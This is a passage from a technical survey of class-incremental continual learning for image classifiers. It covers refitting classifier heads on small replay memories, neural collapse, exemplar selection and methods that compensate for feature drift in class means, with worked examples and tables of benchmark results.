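I think the result was negative mainly because the baseline had already removed most of the imbalance. With all the old data available and equal sampling of classes, new images no longer outnumber old ones in training, so there is little recency bias left to correct. Weight aligning may then do harm by shortening rows that were not too long. The study is good evidence that a learner with full storage should use its compute for balanced replay. It doesn't contradict the gains that BiC and weight aligning made with about 20 stored images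 per class.

Prabhu and colleagues also tried training only the last layer on the Google Landmarks stream. They allowed it three times as many steps as full training, because each step takes less computation. With the ImageNet body, it scored 23.7 points below full training. With a stronger body, pretrained on a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet, the gap was 9.5 points. Training only the last layer of the stronger body also beat full training of the weaker one, by 8.1 points on average over the stream.

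## Retraining only the last layer on a small memory

Refitting the head on stored examples can correct the direction of a row of weights, as the quarter-turn example required. But BiC fits only two numbers, while refitting ResNet-18's 100-class head means estimating about 51,000 weights, typically from 2,000 stored images. The result depends mostly on whether the stored images have features like those of unseen images.

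### The procedure

1. Before training on a new task, set aside a few stored images of each class. They train neither the body nor the head.
2. Train on the new task as usual, with the remaining stored images for replay.
3. Freeze the body and run every stored image through it to get current features.
4. Fit a new head to the features of the images that were not set aside, giving every class equal weight and penalising large weights.
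5. Repeat step 4 with several penalty strengths, and keep the head that is most accurate on the set-aside images. If the old head is more accurate than all of them, keep the old head.

Step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} -\log p_k(z_i) \; + \; \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $n_k$ is the number of images of class $k$, $z_i$ is the current feature vector of image $i$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Averaging within each class has the same effect as sampling classes evenly. Without it, new classes with 500 images each would again outweigh old classes with 20. The refit needs only one pass of 2,000 images through the body and then a small regression.

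The set-aside images are necessary because the body has trained repeatedly on the others. *Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of this repeated training mathematically. A random sample of a class is unbiased as a set of images, but once the body has trained on it, the body's features for those images differ systematically from its features for the rest of the class. This mismatch is zero at the input and grows with depth, so it is largest in the features that the head uses.

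Cross-validation, the usual remedy for scarce data, doesn't solve this problem. It fits the head on some of the images and tests it on the rest, changing the split each round, but the body has already trained on all of them.

With 20 images per class, setting aside three leaves only 17 for replay and for the fit. The check is also noisy, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 300 images has a standard error of about 3 points. The check can detect a large improvement but can't reliably rank similar penalty strengths.

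### Retraining the head alone or the whole network

The clearest evidence for freezing the body comes from experiments on unbalanced data without a sequence of tasks. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 on an unbalanced version of ImageNet and then retrained different parts of it.

| Part retrained | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
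| None | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole network, a tenth of the learning rate | 61.9% | 45.6% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Last block and head | 61.4% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Head only | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining the head alone lost about 4 points on the common classes and gained 19 on the rarest. Retraining the body as well made the result worse, probably because the body overfitted the few images of the rare classes.

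Kang and colleagues kept the direction of every row in the head and learned only one scale per class. This gave 49.9% accuracy, slightly better than a full refit. Dividing each row by a power of its own length, $w_k / \|w_k\|^\tau$, gave 49.4% with no further training beyond choosing $\tau$. The directions were already good because all the classes had trained together. In continual learning the old rows may point the wrong way, so a full refit has more to gain, but it also has fewer images per class to work with.

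In continual learning, the same idea first appeared as balanced fine-tuning, which also updates the body. Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*, train each new task in two phases. The first lasts 40 epochs and uses all the new images together with the stored ones. In the second, they cut each new class to as many images as an old class has and train the whole network for another 30 epochs, starting from a tenth of the original learning rate. Discarding most of the new images could make the network forget what it just learned about the new classes, so they add a temporary distillation loss on those classes' outputs.

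On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks with 2,000 stored images, Castro and colleagues' method averaged 63.4%, iCaRL 58.8% and BiC 63.8%. Castro and colleagues also used data augmentation and a different distillation loss, so these figures don't isolate the effect of balanced fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that freezing the body in the second phase would be safer. But they had trained the body on all classes together, whereas a continual learner's body may still need to learn to separate old classes from new ones, and refitting the head can't achieve this.

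### Training the whole network on the memory alone

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) discards the trained network instead of retraining only its last layer. It fills a fixed-size memory with equal numbers of images per class. Once the memory is full, each new image from an under-represented class replaces a random image from the largest class. Whenever the system has to make predictions, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on the memory alone. No row of the classifier can be out of date and no class can dominate, but the network never learns from images outside the memory.

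This baseline did surprisingly well when each method could use each new image only once. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks.

| Stored images | Replay | GDumb |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| 500 | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 41.3% | 61.3% |

GDumb also used CutMix, a strong augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another. When Caccia and colleagues added augmentation to ordinary replay, it reached 40.3% on the same benchmark with 200 stored images, so part of GDumb's lead may come from its training recipe.

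When methods could train on each task for many epochs, GDumb did much worse. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, its final accuracy was 24.1%, against 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC. The gap of roughly 20 points shows how much a network gains by training on all the data as they arrive.

Prabhu and colleagues also report that GDumb averaged 58.4% when the network started with 50 classes and then added one class at a time, well ahead of BiC at 47.1%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 24.1%, because the memory in this test always held 20 images per class and ended with 2,000 images of 100 classes, as in the 20-task test. A network trained from scratch on that memory should score about the same in both tests.

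*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) argues that GDumb avoids a real difficulty, since a network trained from scratch can find weights that suit all the stored examples at once, while a network that continues from old weights stays near the solution for the first task. It also objects that GDumb transfers nothing from one task to the next, which reduces continual learning to choosing what to store. Refitting only the head keeps the transfer, because the body has trained on every image in the stream. GDumb is still a useful baseline, because if a refitted head on the current body is no more accurate than GDumb on the same memory, the body's training on the rest of the data has added nothing. *FETCH* (2024) combines the two approaches by using GDumb's balanced memory with a fixed pretrained encoder and retraining only the classifier after each task.

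Bobiev, Khan and Kazmi (2021), in *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers*, compared such methods on a frozen body pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only a small classifier on top, with one convolutional layer before its output layer. The first method trains this classifier on the memory alone, as GDumb would. The second trains it with ordinary replay and then applies BiC. The third, their own, trains a separate small classifier for each task, using stored images of older classes as negative examples, and freezes each one when its task ends. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

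| Stored images | Memory alone | Replay and BiC | One small classifier per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.8% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 49.0% | 63.5% |
| 2,000 | 48.7% | 54.7% | 65.8% |

Each task's classifier trained on all 500 images per class, and it doesn't go out of date if the body is frozen. Refitting all the classifiers on the memory discards what they learned from the full data. Refitting therefore makes most sense when the body has changed so much that the old classifier weights no longer fit its features.

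### The head needs a larger memory than the body

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how much stored data the head and the representation each need. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and photographs of birds, splitting each dataset into ten tasks. They stored a fixed percentage of every task's images in memory, and each batch drew equally from every task. They compared shallow forgetting, the accuracy lost with the model's own head, to deep forgetting, the accuracy lost with a logistic regression probe trained on the features of the full data.

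A small memory removed most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the memory grew. The gap closed only near 100% replay, though it was much smaller when each task had its own head. Pretrained bodies showed almost no deep forgetting at any memory size. The gap also appeared with iCaRL and two other replay methods that use distillation, so it isn't specific to plain replay.

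In one variant, they inserted a layer that reduced the features to ten numbers, to imitate models with more classes than features. They trained on CIFAR-100 in four tasks of 25 classes and stored 5% of the images, or 25 per class.

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 points | 26.2 points | 26.1 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 points | 35.1 points | 11.3 |
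| Task-incremental | 18.5 points | 14.9 points | 3.6 |

Deep forgetting was still large here, so a small memory doesn't protect every body.

Refitting the head on the stored images would probably change little here. The model's own head had already trained on those images together with the current body, which is nearly what a refit would do. The batches also gave every task equal weight, so recency bias can explain little of the gap between this head and the probe. The probe did better mainly because it had more images of the old classes, twenty times as many in the 5% case.

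### Neural collapse

The features make the small memory even less informative. If training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, its features settle into a pattern called neural collapse. First, the features of each class's training images converge to their class mean. Second, the class means, measured from the average of all the means, become equally long and equally far apart. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centred means is then $-1/(K-1)$, so three class means point 120° apart and a hundred are almost at right angles. Third, the rows of the head align with the centred means.

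Lanzillotta and colleagues found this pattern in all three continual learning settings, though with separate heads it appeared only within each task. The collapse was stronger when the memory was smaller. Only images in the training set collapse. For an old class, these are the stored images, and the other images of the class keep some of their spread.

The centred means add up to zero, so they span a space $S$ of at most $K - 1$ dimensions. Once the rows lie in $S$, adding a vector $u$ orthogonal to $S$ to a feature vector $z$ does not change any logit, because $w_k \cdot (z + u) = w_k \cdot z$. The loss gradient therefore changes the features only within $S$. Only weight decay, which shrinks all the network's weights slightly at each step, still changes the features' component orthogonal to $S$. It multiplies that component by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is now the strength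 of the weight decay.

Without replay, the mean of an old class has almost no component left in $S$ soon after the task switch, just like the mean of a class that the network has never trained on. Whatever still separates it from other old classes lies mostly outside $S$, where it decays. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-100, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$, and a task lasts about 15,600 steps. If the formula held throughout nine further tasks, the component outside $S$ would shrink to about a quarter of its size.

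### What a small memory guarantees

To measure how well two classes remain separable, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class means, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The trace, $\text{Tr}$, adds up the variances of all the features.

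Suppose the mean feature vector is $(2, 0)$ for cats and $(0, 2)$ for dogs, and each feature has a variance of 0.5 within each class. The squared distance between the means is 8, and the variances sum to 2 over both features and both classes, so their ratio is 4. Swapping the two coordinates leaves the ratio at 4, but moving both means to $(1, 1)$ reduces it to 0. The ratio therefore changes with damage to the body but not with a mismatch with the head.

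The signal-to-noise ratio can underestimate separability. A better measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top (\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, compares the distance between the means with the variance in the direction between them. In the example it is 8. This distance is never smaller than the signal-to-noise ratio, because the variance in one direction can't exceed the total variance.

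To model replay, they assume that the features of an old class combine two parts. A share $\pi$ behaves like fully trained, collapsed features, and the rest behaves like the features of a class without replay. Up to constant factors, the ratio between two old classes is then

$$\text{SNR} \sim \frac{r^2 \beta + v^{2s}}{r^2 \delta + \beta + v^{2s}}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

where $\beta$ is the squared length of the centred class means, $\delta$ is the remaining spread of collapsed features, $v = 1 - \eta\lambda$, and $s$ is the number of steps since the collapse. As training continues, $\delta$ and $v^{2s}$ both go to zero, and the ratio approaches $r^2$.

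The limit is easy to derive. The means of the two old classes differ by $\pi$ times the distance between the collapsed means, so the squared distance is proportional to $\pi^2 \beta$. The spread comes from the untrained part and is proportional to $(1 - \pi)^2 \beta$. Dividing the squared distance by the spread gives $r^2$, which is positive whenever $\pi$ is positive.

This bound guarantees that some separability survives, though the amount may be small. The formula doesn't give the value of $\pi$ for a given memory size, and it requires batches that represent all tasks equally. The spread term treats each feature vector as a weighted sum of the two parts. If each image instead belonged to only one part, the limit would be a different function of $\pi$, but still positive for any $\pi$ above zero.

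### Why the stored examples don't determine the head

A head that separates the classes can exist even when the stored features contain too little information to find it. For example, with three features, every stored cat might be at $(2, 0, 0)$ and every stored dog at $(0, 2, 0)$ after the collapse, while unseen animals still vary. Half of the unseen animals are shifted from these points by $(1.5, -1.5, 1)$ and the other half by the opposite amount.

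| Head | Stored animals | Unseen animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cat row $(1, 0, 0)$, dog row $(0, 1, 0)$ | 100% | 50% |
| Cat row $(1, 0, 0)$, dog row $(0, 1, 3)$ | 100% | 100% |

An unseen cat at $(0.5, 1.5, -1)$ gets a cat logit of 0.5 from both heads. Its dog logit is 1.5 with the first head, which misclassifies it, and $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$ with the second. The third feature is zero for every stored animal, so the two heads give identical logits on the memory and have the same loss. A linear probe trained on all the old data would find the better head, because the third feature indicates which way each animal has shifted.

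A penalty on large weights solves only part of this problem. It sets the weight on the third feature to zero, which prevents a large arbitrary weight but produces the first head. Without a penalty, gradient descent leaves that weight where it started, because each update to a row is a multiple of a stored feature vector, and the third feature is zero in all of them. Random initial weights, which Kang and colleagues use, would therefore leave random values in every direction orthogonal to all the stored feature vectors.

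Whether a small memory misses some feature directions depends on how the covariance is estimated as well as on the number of images. Suppose a memory holds 2,000 images, 20 from each of 100 classes, with 512 features per image. The 20 deviations from a class's mean add up to zero, so at most 19 of them are linearly independent. That class's covariance matrix therefore has rank at most 19 and records variation in at most 19 of the 512 directions. Pooling the classes raises the limit from 19 independent deviations to $100 \times 19 = 1{,}900$, more than enough to cover all 512 directions.

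A memory of 2,000 images could in principle describe the shared spread of the classes in every direction, but collapse removes this information. If every stored image's features equaled its class mean, the memory would contain only 100 different feature vectors. These would span at most 100 directions, and the loss would not constrain a classifier row's weights in the other 412.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the rank of the memory's covariance matrices stayed below that of the full data until the memory held nearly all of it. But they measured each class separately, and the number of images limits the rank whatever the features look like. Storing half of the 500 images of a CIFAR-100 class caps the rank at 249, while the full class allows 499. So the measurement can't distinguish collapse from a shortage of images.

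Missing directions can't be the whole cause of the gap. The ten-feature variant still had a 26-point gap in the class-incremental setting, even though the means of 25 or more classes can span all ten directions, leaving none unconstrained.

Another cause is that training pushes the stored images of each class away from those of other classes, while unseen images move less, so the means of the stored images end up too far apart. For example, the stored cats might collapse to 4 on a line and the training foxes, a new class with many images, to 0. A head fitted to these points would put the boundary at 2. If unseen cats average 2.5 and unseen foxes 0.3, the best boundary is nearer 1.4, and the head would label cats between 1.4 and 2 as foxes. This error looks like recency bias, even though the fit weighted every class equally.

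### Replacing the true statistics with estimates from memory

To separate these errors, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers directly from class statistics on Tiny ImageNet. They used linear discriminant analysis, which assigns a feature vector $z$ to the class with the smallest

$$(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

where $\Sigma$ is one covariance matrix for all the classes. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this reduces to the nearest-mean rule. They compared four versions.

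| Means | Covariance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All old data | All old data | Best |
| All old data | Identity | Sharp drop |
| Stored images | Identity | Further drop |
| Stored images | Stored images | Below the network's own head |

The drop in the second row shows that the shape of the classes matters even when the means are exact. The third row shows the further drop caused by the displaced means. In the last row, rebuilding the head from the memory's statistics was worse than keeping the trained head. The covariance here pools all the classes, so a shortage of images limits its rank much less than in the class-by-class measurement.

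The comparison doesn't include stored means with the true covariance, so we can't tell how much accuracy a learner could recover by correcting the covariance alone. Results from Książek and colleagues suggest that the gain could be worthwhile. With a frozen body, using a distance that accounted for each class's spread added 7 points on ImageNet-R.

### Choosing which examples to store

Herding chooses images whose average is close to the class mean. This suits a nearest-mean classifier, but a linear head also depends on how the class is spread around that mean. Coverage methods choose images so that as many of the other images as possible lie within a fixed distance of a stored one.

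The table compares three ways of keeping three of the five images from the herding example, using a radius of 1.5 for coverage. The mean of all five images is $(3, 3)$, and their average squared distance from it is 6.0.

| Method | Images kept | Distance from stored mean to class mean | Average squared distance from stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the class mean | A, B, C | 1.67 | 0.89 |
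| Herding | A, E, B | 0.47 | 3.78 |
| Coverage | B, D, E | 1.20 | 5.56 |

Coverage picks B first because A and C are both within 1.5 of it, then picks the two isolated images. This selection preserves most of the spread but gives a less accurate mean than herding. Keeping the images closest to the mean, as Castro and colleagues do, loses most of the spread.

Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026) point out in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* that a body trained on labels compresses directions that don't help separate the current classes, even though some of those directions may separate classes that arrive later. Images chosen because they represent a class well in the current body's features alone may therefore be a poor choice after the next task.

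Their method, MERS, measures coverage in two feature spaces at once. One comes from the current classifier, and the other from a network trained without labels, whose features are usually spread more evenly. For a set of stored images $L$, it maximises

$$F(L) = \sum_m \alpha_m \, \big|\{\text{images within } \delta_m \text{ of an image in } L, \text{ in feature space } m\}\big|$$

where $\delta_m$ is the radius in space $m$. The weight $\alpha_m$ stops one space from dominating merely because its neighbourhoods contain more images. Choosing one image at a time, always the one that adds most to $F$, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value.

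Yanowsky and Weinshall tested MERS with three replay methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It beat selection in a single feature space throughout, with the largest gains at small memory sizes. But selection can't prevent the collapse, because the features of images that cover a class well when stored may still shrink to one point after the body has trained on those images for several tasks.

### Tested and proposed remedies

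Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but seldom on a head refitted after drift.

| Remedy | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each class | Tested | Kang and colleagues gained 5 points over ordinary training on unbalanced data |
| One scale per class | Tested | As good as a full refit on unbalanced data, but can't turn a row |
| New rows that start as long as the old ones | Tested | Lanzillotta and colleagues saw almost no effect on forgetting or accuracy |
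| Set-aside examples | Tested for other uses | BiC fits two numbers on them, and Bobiev and colleagues also use them to decide when to stop training |
| Augmented examples | Tested for whole networks | Helped Caccia and colleagues' replay |
| Selection by coverage | Tested with replay | Better than selection in one feature space, especially with small memories |
| Shared covariance from replayed images | Tested | Less accurate than the trained head |
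| Reducing collapse and moving the means inward | Proposed | Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest it as future work |
| Shared covariance from set-aside images | Not tested in these studies | Would avoid features that the body has fitted |

The last two address the cause found in these experiments. Estimating the covariance from set-aside images takes many images, but the classes can share one estimate, and some of the images can come from new classes. Each new class in CIFAR-100 has 500 images, so a learner could set aside 50 from each of ten new classes. That would give up to 490 independent deviations from the class means, nearly enough for 512 features. The estimate would still be noisy, and it would be useful only if the features of old classes vary in roughly the same directions as those of new ones.

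A common way to handle a noisy covariance estimate $\hat\Sigma$ is to blend it with a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_a = (1 - a) \, \hat\Sigma + a \, \bar\sigma^2 I$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ this gives the nearest-mean rule, and with $a = 0$ it relies entirely on the estimate. Like the weight penalty, $a$ can be chosen on set-aside images, though these must differ from the images that produced $\hat\Sigma$.

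Setting aside more images for the head leaves fewer for replay, but Lanzillotta and colleagues' results suggest that the body may need fewer images than the head. A learner could train the body on part of its memory and reserve the rest for the head. None of these studies tested such a split with a full refit. BiC lost accuracy as its held-out share grew, but it gains little from extra images, whereas a full refit has thousands of weights to estimate. Refitting on synthetic features drawn from saved class statistics avoids the trade-off, and the section on pretrained bodies explains when that works.

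## Updating class means when no old examples were kept

A nearest-mean classifier keeps up with a changing representation only if the learner recomputes the class means, which requires old images. Some learners can't keep any. *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of medical images and of user data covered by European privacy law, which lets users ask a company to delete it.

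At the end of a task, a learner that kept no old examples has the mean of every old class, the old and new versions of the body, and the new task's images. The old means are in the old body's feature space. The learner can pass the new images through both versions and measure how far each image's features moved. It has no images of the old classes, so it must use these movements to infer how the old means moved.

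In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) tested how much correcting the old class means would improve accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 with Learning without Forgetting, then classified test images from the first few tasks. Outdated means gave far lower accuracy than a model trained on all the data so far. Recomputing the means from the old training data closed a large part of that gap, so outdated means caused much of the loss.

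### A shift averaged from nearby samples

The oldest of these methods is Semantic Drift Compensation, from Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*. Let $z_i$ be the features of new image $i$ in the old body and $z_i'$ its features in the new one. The method moves an old class mean $\mu$ by a weighted average of the new images' movements:

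$$\hat\mu' = \mu + \frac{\sum_i w_i (z_i' - z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\|z_i - \mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's influence falls with its distance from the mean.

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and two new images have features at squared distances 1 and 4 from the cat mean. The first image's features move by $(1, 0)$ and the second's by $(0, 1)$. Their weights are $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, or 0.82 and 0.18 after dividing by their sum. The cat mean therefore moves by $(0.82, 0.18)$. An unweighted average would have moved it by $(0.5, 0.5)$.

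*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) describes the method as applying one global shift, the plain average over all new images, to every old class. In the original method, however, the weights depend on the class mean, and each old class gets its own shift. The difference matters because drift is uneven. For instance, *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026) reports that forgetting varied widely between kinds of image when a pretrained model was fine-tuned on one kind after another.

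Yu and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 200 bird species in six tasks, with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. Correcting the old class means raised final accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3% with plain training, and from 54.2% to 56.4% with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The correction helped more when nothing restrained the drift, but the resulting 49.3% was still slightly below the 50.3% reached by freezing the body after the first task.

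The method's weak point is that the weights are only relative. If the two new images lay at distances 5 and 6 from the cat mean, both weights would be tiny, but after the division the nearer image would still get 99.6% of the total weight. The formula therefore returns a shift even when no new image is near the old class.

### Altering new images to resemble an old class

Goswami and colleagues address the shortage of nearby images by creating some with a method called Adversarial Drift Compensation. It borrows from adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels to make a network misclassify it. The method takes these steps for each old class:

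1. It picks the 100 new images whose old-body features are closest to the class mean.
2. It changes their pixels in three steps, each in the direction that most reduces the distance between the image's old-body features and the mean.
3. It keeps the altered images that the nearest-mean rule, in the old features, now assigns to the old class.
4. It passes these through both versions of the body and adds their average movement to the mean.

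Step 2 repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\nabla_x \|f_{\text{old}}(x) - \mu\|^2}{\big\| \nabla_x \|f_{\text{old}}(x) - \mu\|^2 \big\|}$$

with a step size $\alpha$ of 25. An ordinary attack tries to keep the change invisible, but nobody has to look at these images, so the only limit is the valid range of pixel values. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, an average of 59 of the 100 images passed step 3 after the last task. Five steps instead of three raised this to 69 but hardly changed accuracy.

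The method assumes that if a fox image is altered so that the old body gives it a cat's features, its features will shift as a cat's do when the body is updated. This isn't guaranteed, because two images can have identical features in one version of the body and different ones in the next. Goswami and colleagues tested the assumption with old data and found that altered images closer to the old mean in the old features also tended to be closer to the true mean in the new features. They credit distillation, which keeps the two versions of the body similar, so the method may work less well after training without such a constraint.

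They also measured the cosine between the estimated and true movement of each class mean on five tasks of CIFAR-100. For the weighted shift, the cosines centred on about 0.15 after the second task, and some were negative, meaning that the correction moved the mean partly in the wrong direction. For the altered images, the cosines centred on about 0.9 at first and fell to about 0.7 on later tasks.

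### Learning a map from old features to new ones

Learnable Drift Compensation, the method of Gomez-Villa and colleagues, replaces the shift with a linear map. It fits a matrix $T$ that minimises the average of

$$\|T z_i - z_i'\|^2$$

over the new images, and then replaces each old mean $\mu$ with $T\mu$. Filus and colleagues fitted a map of this kind in the opposite direction, with old images, to diagnose drift. Here the learner has only new images and needs the map for the repair itself.

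If a linear map $T$ correctly updates the features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of a class's images, it also correctly updates their mean, because the average of $T z_1, \dots, T z_n$ is $T$ times the average of $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The learner can therefore apply $T$ to the stored mean without the individual images.

The quarter turn from the section on bias correction shifts cats by $(-2, 2)$ and dogs by $(-2, -2)$, so no single shift describes both, but the map can.

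Suppose the new task has two foxes, at $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, which the same turn takes to $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. They shift by $(-2, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$. Any weighted average of these lies on the line segment between them, which contains neither the cats' shift nor the dogs'. The map has no such trouble. Subtracting the first fox from the second shows that $T(1, 0) = (0, 1)$, and subtracting that from the first fox shows that $T(0, 1) = (-1, 0)$. These are the columns of the matrix:

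$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Old mean | True new mean | Weighted shift, $\sigma = 1$ | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−0.62, 0.62) | (0, 2) |
| Dog | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−2.18, 2.18) | (−2, 0) |

With the shifted means and the foxes' own new mean at $(-1, 1.5)$, the nearest-mean rule labels the average cat a fox and the average dog a cat. With the learned map, the rule labels all three averages correctly. Shifts estimated from altered images could also correct for the turn, because a shift only has to be correct at one point. If a fox were altered until it sat exactly at $(2, 0)$ and then turned with the cats, it would give the right shift of $(-2, 2)$.

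The map can be fitted on unlabelled images. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained a body without labels on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and computed class means from the 5% of images that had labels. Accuracy was 23.2% with outdated means, 25.8% with the weighted shift and 32.8% with the map.

### Moving whole distributions

A class mean doesn't capture how the class's features spread around it, and in several earlier results, using that spread improved accuracy by several points. AdaGauss, a 2024 method by Rypeść and colleagues, stores a mean and a covariance matrix for each class and updates both. According to Xu and Krawczyk, it learns a map from old features to new ones, samples points from each old class's Gaussian distribution, passes them through the map, and computes a new mean and covariance from the results.

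If the map is linear, the learner can skip the random points, because the new covariance is $T \Sigma T^\top$. Suppose cats have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. After the quarter turn, the variances are 0.25 and 1. If a cat is 1.5 above the new mean in the second feature, its squared distance divided by the variance is $2.25/1 = 2.25$. With the outdated covariance, the result would be $2.25/0.25 = 9$, and the classifier might reject the cat.

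The random points are necessary when the map is nonlinear, because mapping the old mean can give a different result from averaging the mapped features. For example, suppose a class has two images with a single feature, which is −1 in one image and 1 in the other, so the class mean is 0. A map that sets negative values to zero sends the images to 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5, but it sends the old mean to 0.

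Both AdaGauss and Learnable Drift Compensation fit the map after the body has finished training. Xu and Krawczyk's method, BiCyc, trains two maps along with the body, $A$ from old features to new and $D$ from new to old. One part of the loss makes each map accurate:

$$\|D(z') - z\|^2 + \|A(z) - z'\|^2$$

The first term also limits how much the body changes, as distillation does. The second trains only $A$, since accuracy dropped sharply when its gradient could reach the body. Another part of the loss penalizes any difference between a feature vector and the result of mapping it from the old space to the new and back, or the reverse. This discourages maps that flatten some directions. After training, a short extra phase refines $A$ alone.

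On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, AdaGauss reached 46.8%. The first part of the loss raised this to 49.4%, the round trip alone to 47.8%, and both together to 50.6%.

The two lines of work disagree about whether the map should be linear. Gomez-Villa and colleagues got 45.4% with a linear map and 43.7% with a two-layer network. In BiCyc, a linear map did 3.5 points worse than a two-layer network on ten tasks and 4.2 points worse on twenty. Xu and Krawczyk take this as evidence that the drift varies from one part of the feature space to another. But their network has about 264,000 parameters and their linear map about 4,000, and they note that they did not compare maps of equal size. BiCyc also uses 64 features instead of 512, so its linear map has far fewer weights.

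### How much accuracy the corrections recover

The cleanest comparisons apply different corrections after the same kind of training. The table shows final accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with Learning without Forgetting on ten equal tasks, averaged over five class orders. Goswami and colleagues measured accuracy for the trained head and the altered images, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the rest. The two groups' results for outdated means agree to within a point, so the columns are comparable.

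| Data set | Trained head | Outdated means | Weighted shift | Altered images | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.6% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.8% | 28.6% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 34.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 51.4% |

On CIFAR-100, replacing the head with outdated means added about 14 points, and updating the means added 5 more. The weighted shift added almost nothing. Yu and colleagues had tested it with pretrained bodies, or with half of the classes in the first task, and both give the body good features before the drift starts. The body changes much more when training starts from scratch with ten classes.

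Goswami and colleagues compared their corrected means with means computed from stored images. The corrected means did better than means from 20 stored images per class on CIFAR-100 (2,000 in total) and 50 per class on Tiny ImageNet (10,000 in total). The learned map matched 20 images per class on these two data sets and fell slightly short on ImageNet-100. These results are plausible because a mean of 20 images is a noisy estimate, while the learner computed the old mean from all 500 images of the class and only has to estimate how that mean has moved. A learner that kept the images could also replay them during training.

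Pretrained bodies can also drift a lot. Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on car models split into ten tasks. Final accuracy was 53.4% with outdated means, 53.3% with the weighted shift and 62.9% with a learned map, here a two-layer network.

Xu and Krawczyk compared the newer methods on ten and twenty tasks, again from scratch.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks |
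|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted shift | 40.6% | 32.3% | 35.4% | 19.4% |
| Altered images | 46.5% | 35.1% | 38.3% | 25.1% |
| Learned map | 45.4% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 28.5% |
| AdaGauss | 46.8% | 37.9% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| BiCyc | 50.6% | 41.5% | 52.7% | 43.8% |

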